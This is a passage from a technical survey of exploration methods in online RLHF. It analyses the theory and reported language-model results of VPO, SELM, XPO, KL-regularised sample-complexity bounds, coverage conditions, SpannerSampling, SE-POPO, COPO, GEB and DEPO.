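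The remaining differences are about as large as the noise. Xie and colleagues warn that training again with a different random seed can change win rates by 3 to 4 points. Zhang and colleagues average over three runs but give no error bars. The two Zephyr experiments offer a rough check of their own, since VPO and SELM have nearly the same loss and used nearly the same set-up. Their final scores differ by 2.1 points, as much as the whole gain attributed to SELM's bonus. (Their second-round scores agree to two decimals, with and without the length correction, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.)

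The timing of the gains is more favourable to exploration. A learner that explores should do slightly worse at first and better later. After one round, XPO trailed iterative DPO by 22.1 to 23.3 on AlpacaEval-2 and by 18.7 to 19.2 on Arena-Hard. After the third, it led on both, by 27.2 to 24.9 on Arena-Hard. Xie and colleagues had set $\alpha$ to zero for that last round, so any real advantage must have carried over from the earlier ones. SELM on Zephyr was level after one round, slightly behind after two and ahead only after three. VPO showed the opposite pattern, leading by 2 points after the first round and then losing the lead.

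XPO's bonus had a weight of only 0.00001 in the first round and half that in the second. At the start of training, the DPO loss changes by $1/(2\eta)=0.05$ for each unit of a response's log-probability, while the bonus changes by 0.00001. If both terms are averaged over pairs in the same way, the bonus's gradient for each response is about 5,000 times smaller. Small gradients in a consistent direction can add up, but Zhang and colleagues found that a weight of 0.0001, ten times XPO's largest, gave results very similar to iterative DPO. Unless the two implementations scale the term differently, this makes it rather hard to attribute XPO's two-point gain to exploration.

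Other measures show small differences too. On MT-Bench, where a model grades conversations out of 10, SELM's final scores were 7.61 on Zephyr and 8.25 on Llama-3, compared with 7.46 and 8.18 for iterative DPO. In grade-school mathematics, XPO scored 76.0 and its baseline 72.9, though both scored highest after their first round. Zhang and colleagues also report that larger values of $\alpha$ moved SELM's responses towards higher rewards. However, they measured reward with PairRM, which had labelled the training data, so a model that simply exploited PairRM's preferences more would show the same shift.

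The XPO baseline also helps show how much best-against-worst selection contributed in *RLHF Workflow*, which that paper left open. Xie and colleagues ran the same three rounds with two random samples per prompt, and also scored Dong and colleagues' final model, which was trained by selecting from eight. On AlpacaEval-2, selection scored 31.7 compared with 27.3 for random pairs, a gain about twice that from XPO's bonus, but it required four times as many generated responses. On Arena-Hard, selection scored lower than random pairs, at 23.1 compared with 24.9.

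Cen and colleagues ran another language-model test on Reddit summaries, with a small PaLM 2 model as the policy and a larger one as the annotator. The test follows the online set-up of Guo and colleagues, with a buffer of past comparisons that supplies responses for the bonus. VPO's win rate against the supervised model fluctuated more than Online DPO's, especially at $\alpha=0.1$ rather than 0.01, but it ended higher. The larger bonus also did better in direct comparisons with Online DPO. Cen and colleagues suggest that the more varied data delayed learning and then improved coverage, which fits the results but remains a conjecture.

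Their clearest measurements come from simulated problems, averaged over 50 runs. With ten responses and $\eta=1$, a well-chosen $\alpha$ gave slightly more regret than an ordinary fit during the first 100 rounds and less in the long run. Finding neglected responses is unlikely to explain the lower long-run regret, because greedy sampling would soon have compared all ten. The reference policy gives each response a probability of at least 4 per cent, and a Gibbs policy at $\eta=1$ with rewards between 0 and 1 gives each at least 37 per cent of its reference probability.

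## 2024 to 2025: KL regularisation speeds up learning, with coverage or optimism

The guarantees for VPO, SELM and XPO all require on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, the same order as for a learner with no KL penalty. In November 2024, Zhao, Ye and colleagues proved in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* that the penalty reduces this to order $\eta/\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon$ is small. Their algorithm has no exploration bonus, but it needs a reference policy with good coverage. Three months later, a second paper replaced the coverage requirement with an exploration bonus.

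### Why the regularised target is easier to learn

Solving the Gibbs formula for the true reward, as DPO does, and substituting the result into the objective gives, for any policy $\pi$,

$$J(\pi)=\frac1\eta\,\mathbb E_x\log Z_{R^*}(x)-\frac1\eta\,\mathbb E_x\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero at the optimum. Therefore

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)=\frac1\eta\,\mathbb E_x\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

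Now let $\pi$ be the Gibbs policy of an estimate $\hat R$, which is the policy that greedy sampling uses, and let $\Delta=\hat R-R^*$ be the error. Consider the reward functions $R^*+s\Delta$ as $s$ goes from 0 to 1, with Gibbs policies $\pi_s$. The first derivative of $\log Z$ along this path is $\eta$ times the average of $\Delta$ under $\pi_s$, and the second derivative is $\eta^2$ times its variance. Integrating gives

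$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\hat R})=\eta\int_0^1 s\;\mathbb E_x\mathrm{Var}_{a\sim\pi_s}\big(\Delta(x,a)\big)\,ds\;\le\;\eta\,\max_{0\le s\le1}\mathbb E_x\,\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_s}\big[\Delta(x,a)^2\big].$$

So the shortfall is at most $\eta$ times a squared estimation error. (The lemma of Zhao and colleagues uses a single intermediate policy instead of the integral. Its stated equality seems to omit the factor $s$, but the inequality holds either way.) The shortfall depends only on the variance of the error, so an estimate that is too high by the same amount everywhere, which cannot be detected from comparisons, does not add to it.

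Suppose the reference policy writes two responses equally often and the first is better by $e$. The learner underestimates this lead by slightly more than $e$, so it ranks the second response just ahead. Without a KL penalty, it always writes the second response and loses $e$. The penalty keeps it at almost exactly 50/50, with a shortfall of $\frac1\eta\log\cosh(\eta e/2)$.

| Error $e$ | Shortfall with no penalty | Shortfall in $J$ at $\eta=10$ | Shortfall in $J$ at $\eta=1$ |
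|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.133 | 0.0199 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.043 | 0.0050 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.012 | 0.0012 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0031 | 0.0003 |

At $\eta=1$, halving the error divides the shortfall by 4, whereas with no penalty it divides the shortfall by only 2. At $\eta=10$, the first halving divides the shortfall by 3 and the last by 3.9, because the shortfall becomes quadratic in the error only once the error is well below $1/\eta$.

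The error after $n$ observations is typically of order $1/\sqrt n$. The shortfall therefore shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ without a penalty, which gives the $1/\varepsilon^2$ requirement, and like $\eta/n$ with one. Earlier proofs did not reach the faster rate because they bounded the shortfall by the error itself. They used the Gibbs policy's optimality on the estimated objective, but not the margin by which it beats $\pi^*$ there, which is $\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\hat R})$ by the same identity.

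The table makes the penalised learner look better than it is, because the shortfalls are measured against different targets. With a lead of 0.4 and $\eta=1$, the optimal regularised policy writes the worse response 40 per cent of the time. *Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Tiapkin and colleagues, 2023) had already worked out this trade-off for agents that act over several steps and receive an entropy bonus of strength $\lambda$. Its method needs on the order of $1/(\lambda\varepsilon)$ episodes to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best regularised policy. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best unregularised policy, the learner must reduce $\lambda$ in proportion to $\varepsilon$, so the number of episodes returns to order $1/\varepsilon^2$.

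Later that year, *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) gave a similar result for a KL penalty measured from a policy that imitates an expert. Here $\lambda$ is $1/\eta$, so the $\eta/\varepsilon$ rate predates Zhao and colleagues' work by a year. With $N$ demonstrations, the expert's divergence from the imitating policy is of order $1/N$. A penalty of strength $\varepsilon N$ then subtracts only about $\varepsilon$ from the expert's return, and the number of episodes falls to order $1/(\varepsilon^2N)$. A better reference policy therefore allows a stronger penalty, which speeds up learning.

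These papers don't settle whether online RLHF needs exploration beyond KL regularisation. In the preference version of *Demonstration-Regularized RL*, the imitating policy generates all the comparisons, and the online phase collects no further labels. That phase learns how the environment responds to actions, which is already known in language generation because each new token is added to the text. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) adds that both guarantees concern the policy returned at the end, not regret during learning.

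### Two stages of sampling and no bonus

The algorithm of Zhao and colleagues is short. In the version with numerical ratings it goes as follows.

1. Draw $m$ responses from $\pi_0$, each to a new prompt, and collect a rating for each.
2. Fit a first reward estimate by least squares and compute its Gibbs policy.
3. Draw $n$ more responses from that policy and collect their ratings.
4. Refit the reward to all $m+n$ ratings and return the new Gibbs policy.

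The first stage deals with a gap in the squared-error bound. The bound concerns the error under policies $\pi_s$ that lie between the optimal policy and the learner's, and nobody samples from those. Whether data from $\pi_0$ can make the error small there depends on a coverage coefficient,

$$D^2=\sup_{x,a,R_1,R_2}\frac{\big(R_1(x,a)-R_2(x,a)\big)^2}{\mathbb E_{x',\,a'\sim\pi_0}\big[\big(R_1(x',a')-R_2(x',a')\big)^2\big]}.$$

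If $D^2=100$, two candidate reward functions can disagree about some response by up to ten times their typical disagreement on the reference policy's samples. After on the order of $\eta^2D^2$ ratings, the estimated reward is within $1/\eta$ of the true reward at every response. An error of $1/\eta$ changes a Gibbs weight by at most a factor of $e$. So any two policies built from such estimates, or from mixtures of them with the true reward, give each response probabilities within a factor of $e^4\approx55$ of each other, however large $\eta$ is. The second stage's data then cover all the intermediate policies, and $n$ only has to be of order $\eta/\varepsilon$.

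In the three-response example, if the three rewards are unrelated, $D^2$ is 100 because the reference policy produces the third response once in 100 draws. At $\eta=10$, the first stage takes about 10,000 draws, ignoring constants and logarithms. About 100 of those draws produce the third response, which is enough to estimate its reward to within roughly 0.1, or $1/\eta$.

The number of samples in the first stage doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$, so coverage adds a term to the total instead of multiplying the rest. Earlier analyses needed on the order of $C^2/\varepsilon^2$ samples, where $C$ is the largest ratio of any policy's probability for a response to the reference policy's. Zhao and colleagues also prove a bound of order $C\eta/\varepsilon$ under a condition that limits $C$ to policies near $\pi_0$. In the example, both versions of $C$ equal 100. With $\eta=10$ and constants again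 omitted, the three formulas give these totals.

| Permitted shortfall | Earlier analysis | Multiplicative coverage | Two-stage, additive coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 million | 10,000 | 10,100 |
| 0.01 | 100 million | 100,000 | 11,000 |
| 0.001 | 10 billion | 1 million | 20,000 |

With comparisons instead of ratings, both stages grow by a factor of $e^B$, where $B$ is the largest possible reward. The factor is about 2.7 for $B=1$ and 148 for $B=5$.

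Zhao and colleagues say that their result shows the benefit of online data "even without explicit exploration". Neither stage calculates uncertainty or steers sampling towards it. The first stage samples from the reference policy and the second from a greedy policy, so the method explores passively in two batches. It would also suit human annotation, since the policy changes only once, between the batches.

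The coverage assumption takes the place of the enhancer or bonus used in other methods. In the two-response problem on which Xie and colleagues proved that Online DPO fails, the reference policy writes the better response with probability $e^{-\eta/8}$, so $D^2$ is of order $e^{\eta/8}$. The first stage would then have to be exponentially long in $\eta$, which is consistent with their proof.

Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound, for ratings and for comparisons. For any $\eta>4$, any $\varepsilon<1/256$ and any algorithm, there is a problem that takes at least

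$$\Omega\!\left(\min\Big\{\frac{\eta\log N}{\varepsilon},\;\frac{\log N}{\varepsilon^2}\Big\}\right)$$

samples, where $N$ is the effective number of candidate reward functions. The first term is the smaller one when $\varepsilon<1/\eta$, and it matches the second stage. Since the bound applies to algorithms with bonuses too, no exploration device can improve on the $\eta/\varepsilon$ growth in general. A device could still reduce the $\eta^2D^2$ cost of the first stage. In the example, the first stage makes up most of the total until the permitted shortfall reaches 0.001.

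### Optimism in place of coverage

In February 2025, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, removed the coverage assumption by adding a bonus. Their algorithm, KL-UCB, takes its name from the upper confidence bound, the classic form of optimism. After each rating it refits the reward by least squares and adds

$$b_t(x,a)=\min\{1,\;w\,U_t(x,a)\},$$

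where $U_t$ is the uncertainty from the definition of the eluder dimension and $w$ is a confidence width. The next response comes from the Gibbs policy of $\hat R_t+b_t$. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a class of $N$ reward functions with eluder dimension $d$, the regret is, in simplified form,

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T)=O\big(\eta\,d\,\log N\,\log T\big).$$

This was the first logarithmic regret bound for KL-regularised contextual bandits. It grows only linearly with $\eta$ and does not depend on how well the reference policy covers good responses.

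The proof uses optimism to deal with the same intermediate policies $\pi_s$. With high probability the bonus is large enough that $\hat R_t+b_t$ is at least the true reward at every response, so every error is positive. As $s$ goes from 0 to 1, $\pi_s$ moves towards the responses with the largest positive errors, and the average squared error rises. It is therefore largest at $s=1$, under the policy that the algorithm actually samples from. This gives

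$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_t)\;\le\;\eta\,\mathbb E_{\pi_t}\big[(\hat R_{t-1}+b_{t-1}-R^*)^2\big]\;\le\;4\eta\,\mathbb E_{\pi_t}\big[b_{t-1}^2\big].$$

The eluder dimension bounds the sum of the squared bonuses over all rounds. Older proofs had to sum the bonuses themselves. If the squares of $T$ bonuses sum to $K$, the bonuses can sum to as much as $\sqrt{KT}$, which explains the $\sqrt T$ in earlier results.

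The argument breaks down when an error is negative, as the three-response example shows. The third response's estimated reward is 0 and its true reward is 1. At $\eta=10$, greedy sampling draws it so rarely that $\eta$ times the average squared error under the greedy policy is only 0.005, whereas the actual shortfall is 0.25. The greedy learner therefore collects few ratings that could correct the underestimate. If the estimate were 0.3 too high instead, the policy would generate the third response more than 99 per cent of the time, and the new ratings would soon correct the error.

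One step of KL-UCB's proof therefore relies on the bonus. This does not show the algorithm needs it, and in October 2025 Wu and colleagues used a different argument to remove the bonus. Ji, Zhao and colleagues later gave nearly tight bounds for KL-UCB with a finite set of actions.

For rewards that are linear in $d$ features, $\log N$ is also roughly proportional to $d$. The regret bound then implies a sample complexity of order $\eta d^2/\varepsilon$, compared with $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ for the enhancer method of Xiong and colleagues. (Their method learns from comparisons, so its bound also contains the slope factor $1/\gamma^2$.) The improvement is a factor of $1/(\eta\varepsilon)$. At $\eta=10$, this factor is 10 for a permitted shortfall of 0.01 and 1, meaning no improvement, for 0.1. The theorem covers numerical ratings, and Zhao and colleagues say that known techniques would extend it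 to comparisons. They also prove a version for problems with $H$ steps, whose bound has an extra factor of $H^2$.

They also suggest that the theory explains RLHF's efficiency in practice. Models such as Claude and DeepSeek-R1 improved substantially with tens of thousands of samples or thousands of training steps, far fewer than older applications of deep reinforcement learning needed. But those models were also extensively pretrained, which would speed up learning with or without a KL penalty. Several recent recipes improve models without the penalty, so the comparison is weak evidence that the penalty makes RLHF efficient.

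### What coverage means for a language model

A coefficient of 100 is natural with three responses, but a language model can produce an astronomical number. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, distinguish two conditions. Global coverage requires

$$\max_{x,a}\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}\le C$$

for every possible policy $\pi$, including one that always writes the same unlikely response. The smallest valid $C$ is therefore one divided by the probability of the rarest response. A response of 200 tokens to which the reference policy gives probability 1/2 each has a total probability of about $10^{-60}$, so $C$ is at least $10^{60}$. No useful guarantee can depend on a number of that size.

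Local coverage requires the same thing, but only of policies within a fixed KL divergence of $\pi_0$. These policies can still have a large ratio on an uncommon response, because the divergence is an average. For instance, a policy could write a response one time in 20 when the reference policy writes it once in 10 billion, and still have a divergence of only about 1. Song and colleagues point out that the ratio can grow exponentially in this way, so they have to assume that the local coefficient is reasonably small.

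Gibbs policies are easier to cover because, with rewards between 0 and 1, their ratio to the reference model $\pi_0$ never exceeds $e^\eta$, regardless of response length. A strong penalty (small $\eta$) is therefore enough to guarantee coverage of the optimal policy, but with a weak penalty, coverage depends on the quality of the reference model.

Song and colleagues use the two conditions to compare offline DPO with reinforcement learning against a reward model. They call the second method "online RLHF", but only its sampling is online, since the reward model is trained on a fixed set of comparisons. They prove that DPO needs global coverage to reach the optimal policy, while the online method needs only local coverage. The DPO loss is computed only on responses in the dataset, so a policy can fit it well while giving high probability to responses that $\pi_0$ never generates. The online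 method computes the KL penalty on responses sampled from the current policy, so a shift toward such responses raises the penalty.

New samples are therefore useful even when nobody labels them. Song and colleagues tested this with hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which applies the DPO loss to the stored comparisons and uses unlabelled samples from the current policy to control the KL divergence. On Reddit summaries, HyPO had a higher GPT-4-judged win rate than DPO and stayed closer to the reference policy. It also did better on general chat benchmarks, including AlpacaEval 2.0. Some of online DPO's advantage over offline DPO in earlier experiments may also come from better control of the KL divergence rather than from finding better responses to compare.

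The coefficient $D^2$ in the two-stage method measures disagreement between reward functions instead of ratios between policies. Neither condition implies the other, according to Zhao and colleagues. With $d$ linear features, some sampling policy always makes $D^2$ of order $d$, but it has to be chosen for that purpose, and developers don't choose a supervised model that way. The problem may be worse with large neural reward models. Two of them can agree on nearly all ordinary text but disagree sharply about a strange response. One such disagreement makes $D^2$ large, because the definition takes the worst case over all responses.

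The practical evidence for coverage is more encouraging. Zhao and colleagues cite findings that a reference model can solve most problems in a mathematics dataset given several attempts, and that picking the best of its samples is competitive with well-tuned reinforcement learning on open-ended conversation. These findings suggest that good responses often appear among a manageable number of samples. They provide little evidence about prompts where every sample fails, which is where exploration methods could help most.

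### When the base model rarely produces good responses

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, study that harder case, counting the responses that the learner gets rated separately from those it generates. They assume that the policies are Gibbs policies with $d$ linear features and that the learner discovers a response's features only by sampling it. They measure coverage by $C^*$, the largest value of $\pi^*(a\mid x)/\pi_0(a\mid x)$.

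Good coverage turns out to be unnecessary for saving labels, since XPO has a guarantee of order $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ whatever $C^*$ is. But it is necessary for saving computation. With rewards between 0 and 1 and at least $\eta^3$ features, Foster and colleagues construct problems on which any algorithm must either have a fixed fraction of all possible responses rated or generate at least

$$\Omega\big(\min\{e^{\eta/2},\,C^*\}\big)$$

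samples. The construction hides one good response among many. The learner can draw from the reference policy until the response appears, which takes about $C^*$ draws. Or it can try other policies in the class, but nearly all of them almost never write the hidden response, and searching for one that does takes time exponential in $d$.

So a bonus cannot, in general, make a rare response easy to find. The limit is mild at $\eta=10$, where $e^{\eta/2}$ is about 148, but at $\eta=40$ that factor is about 485 million. Foster and colleagues also note that Online DPO is data-efficient when $\eta$ times the reward range is below 1, so the difficulty they identify arises only under weaker penalties. The hard problems use a single prompt, which leaves open whether a learner could do better by training on easier prompts first.

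The paper's algorithm, SpannerSampling, reaches this computational limit up to polynomial factors. In its first phase, it draws many pairs of responses from $\pi_0$ and requests ratings only when the uncertainty about their difference in features, measured much as in GSHF, exceeds a threshold $\nu$. Drawing more pairs makes the learner more likely to find the rare, useful ones, while the number of ratings stays below a bound that depends on $d$ and $\nu$. In the second phase, the algorithm repeatedly fits a reward and draws one response from $\pi_0$ and the other from a truncated Gibbs policy. Truncation sets the estimated reward difference to zero wherever the first phase left it uncertain, so the policy falls back on the reference probabilities there, whereas an optimistic method would raise the estimate. SpannerSampling searches for unusual responses in the first phase, by selecting which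 of the reference policy's samples to label.

SpannerSampling needs on the order of $\eta d^2/\varepsilon$ ratings when $\varepsilon\le1/\eta$, which is again the fast rate from a squared-error bound. The number of generated samples is of order $C^*\eta^2$ times the square of the number of ratings. With 100 features, $\eta=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the algorithm needs about 10 million ratings and $10^{16}\,C^*$ samples, ignoring constants. The result shows that the numbers of ratings and samples need not be exponential in the number of features, but the algorithm is far from usable at this scale.

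Foster and colleagues also prove a limit on methods that explore only by changing the training loss, such as XPO, VPO and SELM. These methods always sample from a policy in the class. Under a standard assumption about computational hardness, no such method can be efficient in both labels and running time on every problem, even if running time may grow as a power of $e^\eta$. The proof encodes a hard logic puzzle in the features, so that a policy whose parameters don't nearly solve the puzzle almost always produces the same uninformative response. XPO's guarantee on labels still holds, but in the worst case no fast algorithm can minimise its non-convex loss. Ordinary gradient training may still work on less contrived problems.

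When good responses are long and rare, the reference policy may still take each step fairly often. Suppose a proof has 50 steps and the optimal policy is twice as likely as the reference policy to take each correct one. The ratio is $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, over the whole proof, but only 2 at each step. (A ratio this large requires $\eta$ times the reward range to be at least 35.) Foster and colleagues give a multi-step version of their algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the largest single-step ratio. It returns to partial responses and explores different continuations. The guarantee assumes that the optimal policy has the same simple form at every step, which does not follow from linear rewards for whole responses. They describe the result as a proof of concept.

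## 2025 to 2026: corrected bonuses and their measured gains on language models

Foster and colleagues showed that no bonus can make every rare response easy to find, but bonuses may still help on ordinary problems. Four papers from 2025 and 2026 tried to fix flaws in the 2024 bonuses. Each paper also reports results for language models trained for three rounds with and without its bonus.

### Comparing against a rival of similar quality

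XPO's guarantee grows with $e^{4R_{\max}}$, where $R_{\max}$ is the range of the rewards, and Xie and colleagues left open whether any practical method could avoid such growth. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* introduces one, SE-POPO, and traces the exponential to a single step in the earlier proofs. Comparisons give information about win probabilities, but those proofs need to bound errors in rewards. Converting one into the other divides by the slope of the logistic function:

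$$|\hat R-R^*|\;\approx\;\frac{|\hat P-P^*|}{\sigma'\big(R^*(x,a)-R^*(x,a')\big)}.$$

An error of 0.001 in the win probability corresponds to an error of 0.004 in the reward when the two responses are equally good, and 0.15 when one has a reward 5 higher than the other.

Comparisons against a weak rival are therefore uninformative. If two responses have rewards 5 and 6 higher than a weak rival's, they beat it 99.3 and 99.8 per cent of the time, and telling them apart takes roughly 1,500 comparisons (for a difference of two standard errors). Against a rival as good as the weaker of the two, they win 50 and 73 per cent of the time, and telling them apart takes about 20 comparisons.

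XPO draws the second response from $\pi_0$, which becomes a weaker rival as training goes on. Reference pairing therefore protects XPO against exponential growth in $\eta$ but exposes it to exponential growth in the reward range. SE-POPO keeps the second sampler fixed for a while and then replaces it:

1. Fix a sampler $\mu$, which is $\pi_0$ at the start.
2. For $T$ rounds, compare a response from the current policy with one from $\mu$, and fit the reward with the bonus described below.
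3. Make the resulting policy the new $\mu$ and repeat, about $R_{\max}$ times in all.

The bonus is the probability of beating the sampler, as the candidate reward function predicts it:

$$R_{t+1}=\arg\max_R\Big\{-\ell(R,\mathcal D_t)+\alpha\,\mathbb E_{x,\,a\sim\pi_R,\,a'\sim\mu}\,\sigma\big(R(x,a)-R(x,a')\big)\Big\}.$$

It depends only on reward differences, so the learner can't inflate it by adding a constant to every reward, and it needs no calibration policy.

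Within one interval, the summed shortfall in win probability is of order $\sqrt{dT}+T\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_0)/\eta$, up to logarithms, where $\pi^*$ here maximises the reward with no penalty. A lemma converts win probabilities to rewards. If the reward of the learner's response exceeds that of the sampler's by at most 1, the learner's shortfall in reward is at most $20R_{\max}$ times its shortfall in win probability. If the difference is more than 1, the conversion fails, but the next sampler's reward will be higher by about 1. After enough intervals, the sampler's reward is within 1 of the best response's. The total number of comparisons is of order $dR_{\max}^7/\varepsilon^2$. For a reward range of 5, $R_{\max}^7$ is about 78,000, compared with 485 million for XPO's exponential factor, though the omitted constants differ.

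Changing the sampler removes the exponential factor, and the bonus limits the regret within each interval. The bonus also breaks the tie correctly on the two-response problem where Online DPO fails, because the optimal policy implies a win rate of about 62 per cent against $\pi_0$, while $\pi_0$ itself implies 50 per cent.

But the theorem is stated in terms of plain reward and requires $\eta$ to grow faster than $\sqrt T$. With a million comparisons per interval, that means an $\eta$ well above 1,000. The theorem is therefore little evidence about whether a learner with a KL penalty of ordinary strength needs the bonus.

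The version that ran on language models is simpler. Computing the full bonus requires new samples at every gradient step, so the implementation keeps only the part that involves the sampler's response:

$$\alpha\,\mathbb E_{x,\,a'\sim\mu}\,\sigma\!\left(-\tfrac1\eta\log\frac{\pi(a'\mid x)}{\pi_0(a'\mid x)}\right).$$

SE-POPO's bonus is XPO's bonus passed through a logistic function. In the experiment, SE-POPO also draws both responses from the current policy and uses each round's policy as the next reference, so the separate intervals disappear. The two methods then differ mostly in how heavily they weight the bonus. At the start of training, the DPO loss changes by 0.05 per unit of a response's log-probability, SE-POPO's bonus by 0.0025 and XPO's by 0.001.

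### Counting responses that never repeat

SE-POPO's bonus does not record how often the learner has already compared a response. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*, put that record into the bonus directly. Their method, COPO, maximises

$$-\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi;\mathcal D_t)+\alpha\,\mathbb E_{x,\,a\sim\pi}\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{N_t(x,a)+\lambda}}\right],$$

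where $N_t(x,a)$ is the number of times the response appears in the data. With $\lambda=1$, a new response earns a bonus of 1 and a response seen 99 times earns 0.1.

The theory starts from linear rewards, where an upper confidence bound on a policy's value adds a multiple of $\|\mathbb E\,\phi(x,\pi)\|_{(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}}$. This norm is large when the data cover the policy's average features poorly. Choosing policies by this bound gives regret of order $\sqrt T$, as in earlier optimistic methods, and the result uses no special property of the KL penalty. When every response has its own feature, the norm equals the count bonus only if the policy puts all its probability on one response. Bai and colleagues state the equality without this second condition. For a policy spread evenly over 100 unseen responses with $\lambda=1$, the norm is 0.1 and the average count bonus is 1. The count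 version is still optimistic, but it explores more than the theorem requires.

A long response almost never occurs twice, so a literal count would be 0 or 1 everywhere. COPO replaces it with a pseudo-count from a coin-flipping network, a device from earlier work on reinforcement learning. Each time a response enters the data, the program attaches a random vector of $+1$s and $-1$s to it. A small network, with hidden layers of 32 and 20 units, learns to predict this vector from the language model's last hidden state. If the same state occurs $m$ times with different random vectors, the best prediction is their average. The positive and negative entries partly cancel, and the mean square of the average is $1/m$ in expectation:

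$$\frac1k\,\|f(x,a)\|^2\approx\frac1m,$$

where $k$ is the length of the vector. The square root of the left-hand side therefore estimates the bonus with no explicit count.

For text, the estimate depends on how the network generalises. The network pools coin flips across similar hidden states, so it counts kinds of response instead of exact strings, as exploration requires. But the regression doesn't guarantee a large output for a response unlike any in the data. A network too small to memorise its random labels would predict values near zero, making the estimated count high everywhere.

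The bonus is also an average over responses that the policy generates, so it can strengthen a rare response once the policy samples it, but it gives no signal about responses missing from the sample. In the three-response example at $\eta=10$, 100 draws from the greedy policy would miss the best response about 95 per cent of the time.

### Whether the earlier bonuses were optimistic

*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* makes a more basic objection. It argues that the formula behind VPO and SELM produces no optimism at all, and its abstract says that under KL regularisation the formula steers the policy towards responses that $\pi_0$ already favours. The proof for the usual KL penalty takes two steps. The first solves the inner maximisation in the bonus:

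$$\max_\pi J(R,\pi)=\frac1\eta\,\mathbb E_x\log\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_0}\,e^{\eta R(x,a)}.$$

The second replaces $R$ by $\frac1\eta\log(\pi/\pi_0)$, as DPO does:

$$\frac1\eta\,\mathbb E_x\log\sum_a\pi_0(a\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}=\frac1\eta\log1=0.$$

The bonus is zero for every policy, so the "optimistic" fit yields the same policies as ordinary DPO. This result is weaker than the abstract's claim, since a constant bonus doesn't favor any policy over another.

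The cancellation occurs because the second step drops the term $\frac1\eta\log Z_R$ from the reward, and the average of that term over prompts is the bonus. VPO and SELM keep the term because they fix the level of the rewards first. The lemma is a fair criticism of the bare formula, which has no definite meaning without a fixed reward level, but it does not apply to the losses these methods derive. The paper's appendix also gives a similar explanation for why the implemented losses work.

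The push towards $\pi_0$ does appear when a different divergence replaces the usual KL penalty. Write the penalty as $\frac1\eta\mathbb E_{\pi_0}f(u)$, where $u=\pi/\pi_0$ and $f$ is a convex function that defines the divergence. The same substitution turns the bonus into

$$\frac1\eta\,\mathbb E_{x,\,a\sim\pi_0}\big[u f'(u)-f(u)\big].$$

For the usual KL penalty $f(u)=u\log u$, and the bracket is just $u$, which averages to 1. For the KL divergence in the opposite direction the bonus becomes $\mathbb E_{\pi_0}\log(\pi/\pi_0)$, and for the Hellinger distance it becomes $\mathbb E_{\pi_0}\sqrt{\pi/\pi_0}$, leaving out constants. Both are largest when $\pi=\pi_0$. In the three-response example, the Hellinger version gives 1 to the reference policy and 0.78 to a policy that writes all three responses equally often, so it rewards staying put. (The theorem also names Pearson's $\chi^2$ divergence,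 but there the bracket is $u^2-1$, whose average is smallest at $\pi_0$, so that bonus would push the policy away.)

According to the same appendix, the repairs in VPO, SELM and XPO don't carry over to other divergences. This seems wrong for SELM's repair. SELM subtracts the average reward of $\pi_0$ from the objective, which gives $\pi_0$ a value of zero under any divergence. The maximum over policies is then at least zero, and it is zero only when $\pi_0$ is the best policy for that reward. Increasing the bonus therefore favours rewards whose best policy differs from $\pi_0$.

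The proposed correction, the General Exploratory Bonus (GEB), begins with a condition. The upward push that a bonus gives to a response's probability should be stronger when past policies have sampled that response less. In practice $\pi_0$ stands in for the past policies. GEB then lets the reward inside the bonus depend on $\pi_0$, which turns $u$ into a function that the designer may choose. Under the usual KL penalty, the three versions tested are

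$$-\mathbb E_{\pi_0}\,\pi(a\mid x),\qquad \mathbb E_{\pi_0}\frac{1}{\pi(a\mid x)},\qquad \mathbb E_{\pi_0}\,\mathrm{arctanh}\big(1-\pi(a\mid x)\big).$$

Maximising any of these bonuses lowers the probability of responses drawn from $\pi_0$. The term in SELM and XPO, $-\mathbb E_{\pi_0}\log\pi(a\mid x)$, belongs to the same family and has the same effect. For the usual penalty, the corrected bonuses therefore push the policy in the same direction as earlier practical methods, but the strength of the push depends differently on a response's probability. If a long response has a total probability of $10^{-60}$, the first version has almost no gradient and the second has an extremely large one, so a usable implementation has to rescale the probability.

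GEB doesn't measure evidence either. A response that is rare under $\pi_0$ counts as unexplored even after a thousand comparisons.

### A bonus computed from past comparisons

*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* returns to the uncertainty that Xiong and colleagues used in GSHF and computes it for a language model. Its method, DEPO, represents each response by the average of the reference model's last hidden states, projected to 512 numbers. With $V_t$ in the role of GSHF's matrix $\Sigma_t$, the uncertainty about a new pair is

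$$b_t(x,a,a')=w_t\,\big\|\phi(x,a)-\phi(x,a')\big\|_{V_t^{-1}}.$$

A standard formula updates the inverse of $V_t$ after each pair, so the calculation takes little compute. The ideal bonus adds $b_t$ to the estimated reward difference inside SE-POPO's win probability, which gives poorly covered comparisons optimistic estimates.

Much of this disappears in the practical loss. To avoid sampling from the policy during training, DEPO evaluates the bonus on stored pairs:

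$$\alpha\sum_{s\le t}\sigma\!\left(\tfrac1\eta\log\frac{\pi(a'_s\mid x_s)}{\pi_0(a'_s\mid x_s)}+b_s\right).$$

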